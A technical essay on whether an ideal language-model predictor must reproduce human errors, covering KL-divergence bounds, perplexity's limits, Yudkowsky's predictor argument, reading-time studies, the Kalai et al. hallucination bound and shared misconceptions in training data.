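The argument that a perfect predictor must reproduce error is valid. A text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, so sampling each word from the right distribution produces every possible text exactly as often as people write it. Any feature a reader can identify from the text alone, such as a misspelling or a rhyme, is therefore equally common in sampled and human text.

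The premise about loss requires a definite population of texts because, as Liu points out, a single sequence of characters has no entropy rate in the probabilistic sense. It also concerns expected loss on text the model hasn't seen. On its training text, a model can score below the entropy by memorising what each writer happened to choose, including mistakes. *Know Your Limits* (2025) offers a proof that pushing a model below the entropy of its training data makes it generalise worse. The loss constrains predictions only in contexts that occur in human text, so a model with a perfect score could respond in any way to a prompt that nobody would write.

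The premise about mistakes requires only that people occasionally err in ways the context doesn't rule out. But the "human rate" is then the error rate in the training text, after spellcheckers and editors have made their corrections.

The sampling premise holds for a base model at temperature 1, but not for an assistant after post-training or for software that always picks the most likely word.

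Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion covers only mistakes that show in the text. Suppose a writer tosses a coin and always reports the result truthfully. An ideal predictor with access only to the text gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. A system that finished the writer's sentences by sampling from these probabilities would misreport half the tosses. So when the context doesn't settle a fact the writer knows, a sampler with perfect predictions makes more false statements than the people it imitates.

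### A thousand words at a 1% error rate

Suppose that people make an error in 1% of words and that the errors are independent. A passage of 1,000 words contains ten errors on average, and the probability that it contains none is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A sampler with perfect predictions would produce about one error-free passage in 23,000.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to reproduce by sampling even a text that the model has memorised. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* and found that it gave the next token a probability of about 99% on average. Text sampled from those predictions would still probably depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

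Real errors aren't independent, because some writers are more careless than others. Suppose that nine writers in ten make an error in 0.1% of words and the tenth makes one in 9.1%. The overall rate is still 1%, but now 33% of 1,000-word passages contain no errors, almost all of them written by the careful writers.

A sampler with perfect predictions reproduces this pattern too, because the words it has already produced become part of the context. Each passage therefore settles early into one of the two styles. At the first word, the probability of an error is 1%. If that word is misspelled, there is a 91% chance that the passage is in the style of a careless writer, and the probability of an error in the second word rises to 8.3%. If the first 50 words are all correct, the probability of an error in the next word falls to 0.11%.

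A prompt has the same effect. If the system continues several paragraphs by a careful writer, perfect predictions assign errors a probability of about 0.1%, not 1%. The system errs at the average human rate only if the openings it continues are as varied as those people write. The argument therefore implies that the system errs as often as the people who might have written the text so far, which can be much less often than people in general.

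### What it costs to misjudge the error rate

No real model has perfect predictions, so the practical question is how closely a nearly perfect one must match the human error rate. Let p be the true probability of a mistake and q the model's. If we sort the possible next words into mistakes and everything else, and compare only the total probability of each group, we discard detail. Discarding detail can never increase a KL divergence, and neither can averaging the probabilities over contexts. The model's reducible loss per word is therefore at least

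d(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

If errors are independent, a model that gets everything right except the total probability of a mistake has exactly this much excess loss. The table below gives the excess loss when the true error rate is 1%, assuming six characters per word.

| Predicted error rate | Extra bits per word | Extra bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0045 | 0.0008 |
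| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.0028 | 0.0005 |
| 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.003 |
| 0.01% | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| One in a million | 0.119 | 0.020 |
| One in a billion | 0.218 | 0.036 |
| Zero | Infinite | Infinite |

These increases in loss are tiny compared with the reducible loss of the best open models. On educational web pages, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated that the best model was still about 0.04 bits per byte above the floor. A model with that much reducible loss could in principle be perfect in every other respect and still give mistakes a total probability of less than one in a billion. On recent web text the estimated gap was about 0.02 bits per byte, which would still allow a total probability of about one in a million.

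The average loss doesn't rule out that the whole gap comes from underestimated mistakes, though nobody thinks it does. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a model has learned how often people err. The loss is even less informative when errors are rarer. If people misspell 0.04% of words, as on the ordinary websites that Flachs and colleagues sampled, understating the rate tenfold raises a model's loss by only about 0.0001 bits per character.

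Comparing models doesn't help either, because other differences between them are much larger. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 base models compress newly published text. Gemma-4-31B compressed news articles to 7.46% of their original size, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base compressed them to 8.25%. The difference is 0.06 bits per byte, about 19 times the increase caused by understating a 1% error rate tenfold. The Qwen model did better on mathematics papers. We can't tell from either result which model assigns more accurate probabilities to mistakes.

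These misjudgements hardly affect the loss, but they greatly affect what a sampler writes. If errors are independent and the model predicts an error in 1% of words, one 1,000-word sample in 23,000 is free of errors. At 0.5%, one in 150 is, and at 0.1%, more than one in three. Predicting 0.1% instead of 1% changes the loss by only 0.003 bits per character.

### Pinsker's inequality

Pinsker's inequality is the standard way to turn a small KL divergence into a guarantee about probabilities. If the divergence of a model from the truth is D nats, then for any event A

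|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(D/2),

where P(A) is the true probability and Q(A) is the model's. A reducible loss of 0.04 bits per character is 0.24 bits, or 0.17 nats, per word. The inequality then guarantees only that the predicted error rate is within 29 percentage points of the true one. For a true rate of 1%, that is almost no guarantee at all.

The inequality is loose here because it gives the same bound for common and rare events. It guarantees a predicted rate within half a percentage point of the truth only if the reducible loss is below 0.00007 bits per word. That threshold is nearly exact for an event with a probability of 50%, but for an event with a probability of 1%, predicting 0.5% adds 39 times that much loss. The two-outcome formula is therefore better for mistakes, but it still doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction. With a reducible loss of 0.24 bits per word and a true rate of 1%,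 it allows any predicted rate from about two in ten billion to 19%.

For whole texts the guarantee is weaker still, because the divergence adds up from word to word. If a model gives an error a 0.5% chance at each word when the true chance is 1%, the divergence is only 0.0028 bits per word, but 2.8 bits over 1,000 words. Pinsker's inequality then allows the model's probability for an event to differ from the true probability by up to 99 percentage points.

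*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* applies the inequality to the entropy rate of model-generated text. It shows that even a model with a very small average divergence can, in the worst case, generate text whose entropy rate is far from that of human text, and that no better bound holds in general. It then measures the difference in four models from 2016 to 2019. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 23.7 on human web text, but as it continued its own output, the entropy of its predictions rose to the equivalent of a perplexity of 61.2. The entropy also rose for the other three models.

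This drift is possible because pretraining tests the model's predictions only on text that people wrote. Once sampling produces an odd token, the model has to continue from a context that may resemble nothing in its training data, and its next prediction may be worse. The model's output can therefore contain more mistakes than human text does, even if the model gives mistakes too little probability when predicting human text.

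The same work describes a correction that raises the model's probability for each whole text to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. It chooses the power that minimises the loss on human text. The corrected model's loss is no higher than the original's and equals the entropy rate of its output. Computing this exactly would require a sum over all possible texts, so the researchers tested an approximation that looks one word ahead. The approximation lowered the perplexity of one small network's generated text by about 20 points. Correcting the overall entropy rate wouldn't necessarily correct the rate of any particular kind of mistake.

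### Why training still favours the human rate

A defender of the argument can reply that the size of the penalty matters less than the direction in which it pushes the model. Language models compute a score for each possible next word and convert the scores into probabilities. In the two-outcome case, the expected gradient of the loss with respect to the score for "mistake" is q − p, the model's probability of a mistake minus the human rate. Training raises the score when q is below p and lowers it when q is above p, and the expected gradient is zero only when the two are equal.

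Training text contains enough examples of common mistakes for a predictor to learn them. At a 1% error rate, a trillion words contain ten billion errors. The predictor also can't ignore these errors, because its loss rises slowly but without limit as the error rate it predicts approaches zero, as the table shows.

Failing to predict errors also increases a model's loss more when the errors cluster. If the context reveals whether the writer is one of the nine careful ones or the careless one, a model that predicts an error rate of 1% for everyone gets the overall rate right but loses an extra 0.027 bits per word by treating all writers alike. That is more than the 0.020 bits it would lose by understating the rate of independent errors tenfold. A model that predicts 0.1% for everyone loses an extra 0.047 bits per word. Training therefore pushes a model harder to learn who makes mistakes than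 to get the overall rate exactly right.

This supports the view that better models will move closer to the human rate, but it doesn't show that current ones have reached it. The 0.047 bits per word is only 0.008 bits per character, a fraction of the estimated gap to the floor. Direct tests of calibration aren't precise enough to settle the question. For 23 Pythia and Qwen models, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the probability each model gave its most likely token with how often that token was right. The average discrepancy ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across models. If the total probability of a mistake is about 1%, a discrepancy of that size could hide most of it. A better test would directly compare the predicted and actual frequency of mistakes in text where people have marked every error.

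Liu converts these losses into lengths of text. A hypothetical judge reads human writing one word at a time, knowing the exact probability of each word under both the human distribution and the model's. The judge stops when the odds that a human wrote the text reach 10 to 1. On average, this takes about log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits of evidence, and each word supplies an amount equal to the model's reducible loss. If the model's only flaw is that it predicts independent errors at a rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, the judge needs about 1,200 words. If it predicts a rate of 0.1%, the judge needs about 160.

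Human judges don't have those probabilities. Liu roughly estimates that people need 5 to 14 times as much text as the ideal judge, based on an online game in which players guessed whether they were chatting with a person or a bot. People would then need between 6,000 and 17,000 words to notice that a model made errors at half the human rate. Such a model could therefore still seem human in any ordinary exchange.

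### Perplexity and correctness

Low perplexity shows that a model is good at predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. Even on tasks where every text is correct, perplexity can be a poor measure of how often the model is right.

Perplexity is an average, so it hides isolated errors. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) studied the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. Their theorem covers transformers, the design behind most language models, that use the usual ways of encoding position and always output the likeliest symbol. Suppose such a model correctly copies every initial segment of some infinite string, and its confidence never falls below a fixed level greater than one half. Then for every sufficiently large length, there is another string that the model copies wrongly with almost the same perplexity. If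 the model is completely certain about the first string, its log-perplexity on the strings it copies wrongly approaches zero as they get longer.

In these transformers, changing one symbol in a very long input barely changes the predictions, and the proof relies on this continuity property. If we flip one digit of the string that the model copies confidently, the model will still output the original string and so get the flipped digit wrong. The surprisal of the correct digit may be high, but it is only one term in a long average. If the model gave that digit a probability of one in a million, its surprisal would be 13.8 nats. Averaged over 10,000 digits, this would add only 0.0014 nats to the log-perplexity.

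Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer and on Gemma 3 4B, comparing a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the log-perplexities of the two strings converged. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

The theorem proves that there is a string that the transformer fails to copy, but not that anyone would write it. It still matters for the premise about the lowest possible loss, because copying has no entropy, so a perfect predictor would copy every string correctly and with certainty. No transformer that meets the theorem's conditions can do this for strings of every length.

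Confidence causes a separate problem. Consider yes-or-no questions, and suppose that a model always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its log-perplexity is

−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c).

A model that is 80% confident and right 80% of the time has a log-perplexity of 0.50 nats. One that is 99% confident and right 85% of the time has 0.70 nats, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity. The more confident model would have to be right 89% of the time to match it. A less accurate model can also have lower perplexity when the more accurate one is underconfident. A model that is right 90% of the time but only 60% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.55 nats, and one that is 80% confident but right only 77% of the time scores slightly better.

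How often this happens depends on how closely the test resembles the training data. Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 digits, and saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

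For ordinary text, perplexity remains a useful indicator of ability. Tan and colleagues found that models that compressed new text better, especially technical text, tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. This comparison spans models of very different sizes, and it doesn't show that a small improvement in one model's loss makes its answers more accurate, or that a model with a low loss writes without mistakes.

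### Typical texts

Perplexity can also describe the text that a model generates. Mudireddy and colleagues proved that when a long text is sampled from a model, its log-perplexity under that model comes close to the average entropy of the model's predictions. Each sampled token may be more or less surprising than average, but its expected surprisal, given the preceding text, equals the entropy of the prediction it was sampled from. Over a long text, the deviations cancel out. The proof requires only that every token that can be sampled has a probability above some fixed positive minimum, so it applies even though each token depends on the earlier ones.

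Information theorists call the texts that meet this condition the typical set. Mudireddy and colleagues checked the result with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling each token from the 100 most likely. The generated texts' log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. For human text, they found that a magazine article's log-perplexity under Llama was several standard deviations above the average entropy of the model's predictions, while that of the excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was below it.

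The typical set explains why a sampler almost never produces the most probable text. With independent errors at a rate of 1%, the most likely pattern for a 1,000-word passage is no errors. Any particular arrangement of ten errors is about 10²⁰ times less likely. But there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to place ten errors among 1,000 words, so the probability of exactly ten errors is 13%, compared with 0.004% for none. The clean passage is outside the typical set because it is too predictable.

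By the same reasoning, the share of words that are mistakes in a long sampled text comes close to the average probability that the model gave to mistakes along the way. This supports the argument's last step, that a sampler can't regularly avoid errors to which the model gives high probability. But the result compares a model's output only with its own predictions, so it holds equally for a model that never errs and for one that writes nonsense. Mudireddy and colleagues note that very long generated texts can be repetitive and ungrammatical and still be typical of the model. When the predictions are only nearly perfect, the error rate of the sampled text therefore depends on the model's probabilities, and a low average loss doesn't guarantee that this rate is close to the human one.

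## Predicting a human mistake compared with making one

A low loss doesn't show how a model arrives at its probabilities. To give a person's mistake the right probability, a system might go through the same faulty steps, or it might work out both the right answer and how that person tends to miss it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting people can take more ability than they have. He was answering the claim that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

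### Text that is easier to write than to predict

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes 8,633 first. Predicting the next number requires factoring 8,633. A computer can instantly multiply primes hundreds of digits long, but factoring the product is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty.

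Given the product, the only uncertainty is which prime the writer put first, so the entropy is at most 1 bit. A predictor that couldn't use the product, and treated all 21 two-digit primes as equally likely, would have a loss of 4.4 bits. At least 3.4 bits of that loss is reducible, but only for a predictor that can factor the product.

Another example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. If a web page lists hashes followed by the original texts, the writer only had to run the function on each text, but a predictor has to work out each text from its hash. Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. Someone writing a news story or the results section of a scientific paper only has to find out what happened, whereas a predictor has to anticipate it.

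Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. An actor who knew you well enough to predict your mistakes could reproduce them on stage without being error-prone herself.

A pupil might often subtract the smaller digit from the larger in each column instead of borrowing, which gives 35 for 71 − 46 instead of 25. If the pupil makes this error four times in five, an ideal predictor gives 35 a probability of 80% and 25 a probability of 20%, for an average loss of 0.72 bits. It needs to model the correct method, the faulty method and how often the pupil uses each. A predictor with perfect arithmetic but no model of the pupil might give 25 a probability of 90% and 35 only 1%, for an average loss of 5.3 bits.

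If the pupil always used the faulty method, a predictor could apply that method without working out the correct answer. Predicting an error therefore requires the correct answer only in some cases, such as when the person sometimes gets it right, or when the error is a distortion of the correct answer, as most misspellings are.

### What the argument leaves open

Most of Yudkowsky's critics accept that pretraining can keep rewarding improvement beyond human ability. They disagree about what this implies for real models.

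One critic replied that a system with limited computing power would often waste it by predicting errors in such detail, and compared predicting someone's random slips to predicting lottery numbers. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produces it. A model that did this would contain a copy of the faulty process, even if it could also do the sum correctly.

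The lottery comparison also applies to Yudkowsky's most extreme example. In it, someone asked to invent words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", and Yudkowsky imagines a mind that gave "mongo" a probability of 20% before hearing it, which would make the word's surprisal only 2.3 bits. The critic objected that predicting the word that well would take so much data and computation that the example is a poor guide to any system people could build.

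Another reply describes a version of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games is nowhere near breaking it, and we learn nothing interesting about that program from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, we can infer little about a model that is far from perfect from what a perfect predictor of text could do.

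Yudkowsky also wrote that the prediction task is harder than being an actual human. Critics pointed out that human brains predict too, since they constantly anticipate sensory input, and the difficulty of doing this perfectly also has no limit. The two tasks can be meaningfully compared only at a stated level of performance. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only that human-level ability isn't enough to solve the prediction task fully. This narrower claim is correct, as the examples with primes and hashes show.

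Yudkowsky's further conclusion, that it would be surprising if GPTs thought the way humans do, is much less secure. Limited resources might lead a model to copy human reasoning steps or to find quite different ones. One commenter proposed testing this by having a model predict the outcome of a news story directly, then predict the written reasoning of a person working out the outcome. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from reproducing steps that people take, and it could reproduce their faulty steps too.

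### The model and the characters it produces

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that language models are best understood as simulators. On this view, the model is like a law of physics, and the people in its text, which janus calls simulacra, are like objects that obey the law. We attribute a failed exam to the student, not to the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer in generated text may reflect the character who gives it rather than the model's ability, and a different prompt might produce a character who answers correctly.

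A base model that continues the pupil's homework should often write 35 for 71 − 46, but the same model should write 25 when it continues the answer key. Neither output alone shows whether the model can subtract.

The view also implies that a model can portray people less capable than itself, but its characters can't be more capable than it is. If a base model continues an answer key to problems that are too hard for it, the text will look like an answer key but contain errors that the author of a real key would not have made.

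Yudkowsky's post ends by rejecting the words "simulator" and "imitator". His disagreement with janus is partly about terminology, because janus also distinguishes predicting a character from being one. The separation between model and character is less clear for an assistant after post-training, because developers have trained it to produce mainly one character.

Alexander (2026) argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that prediction describes how developers train a model, not what kind of mind results. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but a person working on a sum isn't thinking about either. Alexander also draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain learns by predicting its sensory input. If the theory is right, people are predictors in much the same sense as language models, and they still do arithmetic by carrying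 the one.

Alexander's best evidence about models comes from Anthropic's research on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the model represents its position in the line as a spiral curve in a six-dimensional space and compares it with other quantities by rotating such curves. Knowing the training objective wouldn't have been enough to predict this mechanism. Similarly, knowing that a model has learned to predict human errors isn't enough to tell whether it does so by making them internally. But Alexander's argument doesn't rule out visible effects of the objective on a model's behaviour.

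### Better predictors and human readers

Psychologists use reading times to compare a model's predictions with people's expectations. Readers slow down at words they don't expect, so if the model's predictions resemble human expectations, its surprisal at each word should help predict how long people spend on that word.

Until about 2022, better language models usually matched reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse. They tested 17 models in three families, with about 124 million to 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of a story, and from eye-tracking of 10 people who read newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler measured how much each model's surprisal improved a statistical prediction of reading times based on simpler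 information, such as word length. In every family, each larger model improved the prediction less than the next smaller one.

The larger models especially underestimated the time people spent on nouns, adjectives and names. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that names the city where Elvis Presley was born. A large model predicts "Tupelo", but many readers don't. English-speaking children have encountered at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3's training data contained up to 15 trillion tokens. In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023), most models matched human reading times best after only about two billion training tokens, and further training made the match worse. According to *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*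 (2026), the effect persists in models trained on carefully filtered text, so test passages that leaked into the training data don't explain it.

Oh and Linzen also point to human errors that models make less often. For example, people tend to accept sentences like "The keys on the table is rusty" because the nearby "table" interferes with their memory of the plural subject. Transformers make this error much less often, perhaps because their access to earlier words doesn't fade.

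The reading-time results may be weaker evidence about prediction in general than they seem. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) compared models with eye-tracking data from 470 readers. A word's overall frequency and its frequency after the preceding word matched reading times better than statistics for longer sequences did. The neural models generally matched best at the point in training when their predictions most resembled these short-range statistics. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the eyes move on before the brain has fully worked out the context, in which case reading times would mostly reflect quick, shallow expectations rather than everything a reader can predict.

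Two other results support this caution. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, extracted predictions from models' inner layers, which process the text before the final layer produces the output. Inner layers of larger models matched human data at least as well as smaller models did. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that this analysis picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data, which favours models with more layers.

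Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, used people's guesses instead. At least 100 people had typed the next word for each of 3,085 unfinished sentences. Within one family of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the larger ones generally ranked these guesses more accurately. But even the best model gave a probability of only about 25% to words that three in four people had guessed.

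Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people write, not what readers expect. A writer who knows where Elvis Presley was born writes "Tupelo" even if readers don't expect it. The growing mismatch with reading times shows that a model can get better at predicting human writing while its predictions become less like a human reader's, but it doesn't show that the model gets worse at predicting writers' mistakes.

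### Errors that no writer made

Models also make errors they can't have copied from anyone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved that a well-trained base model should be expected to state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

Their proof connects writing statements with judging them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and assume that the training text contains only statements from V. Now make a test in which half the statements come from the true distribution of text and half are random picks from E. A language model can serve as the judge: accept a statement if the model's probability for it is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and reject it otherwise. Then

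err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that a statement sampled from the model is false, and err_judge is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The judge can err by accepting falsehoods, each of which has a probability above 1/|E| under the model. If the judge accepts a tenth of the falsehoods in E, the model must write one of those falsehoods at least a tenth of the time.

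The judge can also reject valid statements. If the ones it rejects make up 30% of real text and δ is zero, the model also puts 30% of its probability on statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the 30% must be on falsehoods. Adding the contributions from both kinds of misjudgement gives the bound, which has a factor of 2 because each kind affects only half of the test.

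Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the accepted statements up or down together would lower the loss, and a flexible model can learn such a simple adjustment.

### The unknown birthday

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model has to complete a sentence that states it. With no other information, and ignoring leap years, the best prediction gives every date a probability of 1/365, for a loss of 8.5 bits. This prediction contains nothing false, because it correctly describes the uncertainty. But sampling software has to pick one date, and the resulting sentence, which states that date as a fact, will be false 364 times out of 365.

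The bound gives almost the same figure. There is one valid statement and 364 false ones, so the threshold is 1/364. Each date's probability is just below that, so the judge rejects them all. It is wrong only on the valid half of the test, which makes err_judge one half. No date reaches the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai was born in autumn. A biographer would have looked the date up, just as the writer who reported coin tosses had seen how they landed.

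A base model could avoid such errors by always writing "I don't know", but people who write about birthdays usually state a date. If the text gives a date in 70% of such contexts and "I don't know" in the other 30%, a calibrated model with no information about the date does the same, and about 69.8% of its responses are false. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would have an infinite loss.

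### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will encounter a fact that is absent from its training data. The chance that the next observation will be new is roughly the share of observations in the sample that occur exactly once. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of further birthday statements should be about people whose birthday isn't in the training data.

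A model with perfect memory could repeat all 200 once-mentioned facts correctly. Its errors would come from other facts that the text left out. The number of once-mentioned facts indicates how many of these there are. The model can only guess at them, and nearly every guess at a date is wrong. A real model may also forget facts it saw only once, which would add errors.

The theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, so that one person's birthday gives no clue to another's. For N training examples, it guarantees with 99% probability that

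err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of facts seen once and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays m is 364. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is 7.7% with a million examples and 18.0% with a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model with an error rate close to s exists, so the bound can't be much higher.

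Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise writes "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it isn't calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model that exactly matched the true distribution would make no errors if the text contained none, although learning that distribution would take an impractical amount of data. These errors therefore come from reducible loss, if the true probabilities describe what people would write about the person named. The formal argument for reproducing human error, by contrast, applies to a predictor with no reducible loss.

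Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues found that most of the popular tests they examined discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know" scores nothing. They propose that the instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right, and a random guess at a birthday would lose about nine points on average.

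A predictor can introduce errors because it can't represent the relevant pattern, as well as because it lacks facts. Kalai and colleagues consider an old type of model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", the model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both, although the first should end with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If the two sentences are equally common, it is wrong at least half the time. Letter-counting can fail for a similar reason. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The word reaches the model as tokens, perhaps "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and found the single D.

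### When the right answer is improbable text

Errors can also come from a tendency that helps prediction, which is to favor probable text. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on tasks with exactly one right answer and varied how probable the text of that answer was. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a high-probability sentence and 13% of the time when it was a low-probability sentence. For reversing a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

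A made-up example shows how this might happen. Suppose a model is deciphering a word, and its decoding favours an unusual but correct candidate over a common one by 10 to 1. If the common word is 50 times as likely in ordinary text, combining the two makes the common word more likely by 5 to 1. Combining them is sensible when the evidence is unreliable, as when reading a smudged letter. But a cipher determines the answer completely, so the frequency of words in other texts shouldn't matter.

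These percentages describe models from 2023 and 2024. A follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model's accuracy on the cipher task ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable. On rare versions of familiar tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word, it did much better than earlier models and almost matched its score on the common versions.

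That appears to be the latest direct test of the effect, and models have improved greatly since. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that decoding also improved when prompts included an explicit strategy, most of all for the less common ciphers. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes a related task in which newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had to copy strings of 1,000 letters. Each string repeated a short pattern of a's and b's, with some letters flipped at random. Each flipped letter is an unlikely continuation that the model has to copy anyway. Models could also struggle with such strings for another reason, such as losing their place in a long repetitive text.

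### Telling an imitated error from a native one

An error is imitated if the model makes it because people made it in the training text, and native if the model would make it without their example. The most direct test is to correct every instance of the error in the training text, retrain the model and see whether the error persists. Deleting the instances is not enough. If researchers removed every false statement of somebody's birthday, the model might have no information about the date and start guessing, which would replace an imitated error with a native one.

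Retraining is practical only for small models. An easier check is to count how often people make the same error in the same kind of text, then change the context so that the writer seems careful and well informed. This change should make an imitated error rarer, but a native error should remain. The table gives the expected results for a base model sampled at temperature 1.

| Error | Do people often make it? | Context shows a careful writer | Training text corrected |
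|---|---|---|---|
| "recieve" | Yes | Rarer | Nearly disappears |
| 35 for 71 − 46 in a pupil's homework | Yes, for pupils who don't borrow | Rarer | Nearly disappears if the model can subtract |
| An invented birthday | Seldom | Remains | Remains |
| Three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" | Seldom | Remains unless the writer spells it out | Remains |

Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives weaker evidence of whether an error is its own or a prediction of a human one. Guesses at an unknown fact tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at a birthday did, while popular misconceptions should produce more consistent answers. But human typing errors also vary, and a model's own errors can persist, as when DeepSeek-V3 got a letter count wrong in all ten trials.

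The check with a careful writer can also fail. If nearly everyone makes an error, including careful writers, a model that learned it from people will repeat it in every context. And if a model writes 35 for 71 − 46 in an answer key as well as in the homework, it may have learned the pupils' method too broadly, or it may be bad at subtraction for reasons unrelated to the pupils' mistakes. Only retraining on corrected text would distinguish these two explanations.

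## Shared misconceptions, biases and lies

Imitated errors are most likely where many people make the same mistake, because shared mistakes don't cancel out in the training text.

### When most writers are wrong

Suppose 70% of the writers who explain some everyday phenomenon give the same false explanation, 30% give the true one, and nothing in the context indicates which group a writer belongs to. Sampling from an ideal predictor at temperature 1 would then produce the false explanation 70% of the time, and always picking the most likely continuation would produce it every time. More training text of the same kind would only make the estimate of 70% more precise.

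If the 70% were instead spread evenly over ten false explanations, each would have a probability of 7%, and the true one would be the most likely at 30%. If each explanation is a single word, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. This raises the probability of the true explanation from 30% to 65%. With a single shared falsehood, the same setting lowers it from 30% to 16%.

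Training might favour true claims because of their compressibility as well as their frequency. A good predictor is a good compressor, and a model can compress many correct answers into one rule but has to memorise random mistakes one by one. However, a false rule that people apply consistently can be as compact as a true one, so on this reasoning compression favours consistent claims, whether or not they are true.

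Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the idea by training small transformers on 5,000 mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then divided the probability of the correct solution by the total probability of that solution and every wrong one the error-generating program could have produced. A model that merely matched frequencies would score 50%. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading. If the correct solution had a probability of 50% and ten wrong ones had 5% each, the correct solution would be more probable than any wrong one, even though half the probability was on errors.

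When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When each type of problem had one consistent false rule, the share was 44–49% at every model size, and most of the shortfall from 50% was due to the false solutions being shorter. Models with 0.4 to 3 billion parameters gave similar results on a related test, about 55–57% for random errors and 49–51% for a consistent rule. The model preferred the consistent falsehood in 72% of pairs when it outnumbered the truth by 60 to 40, and in 90% when the ratio was 80 to 20.

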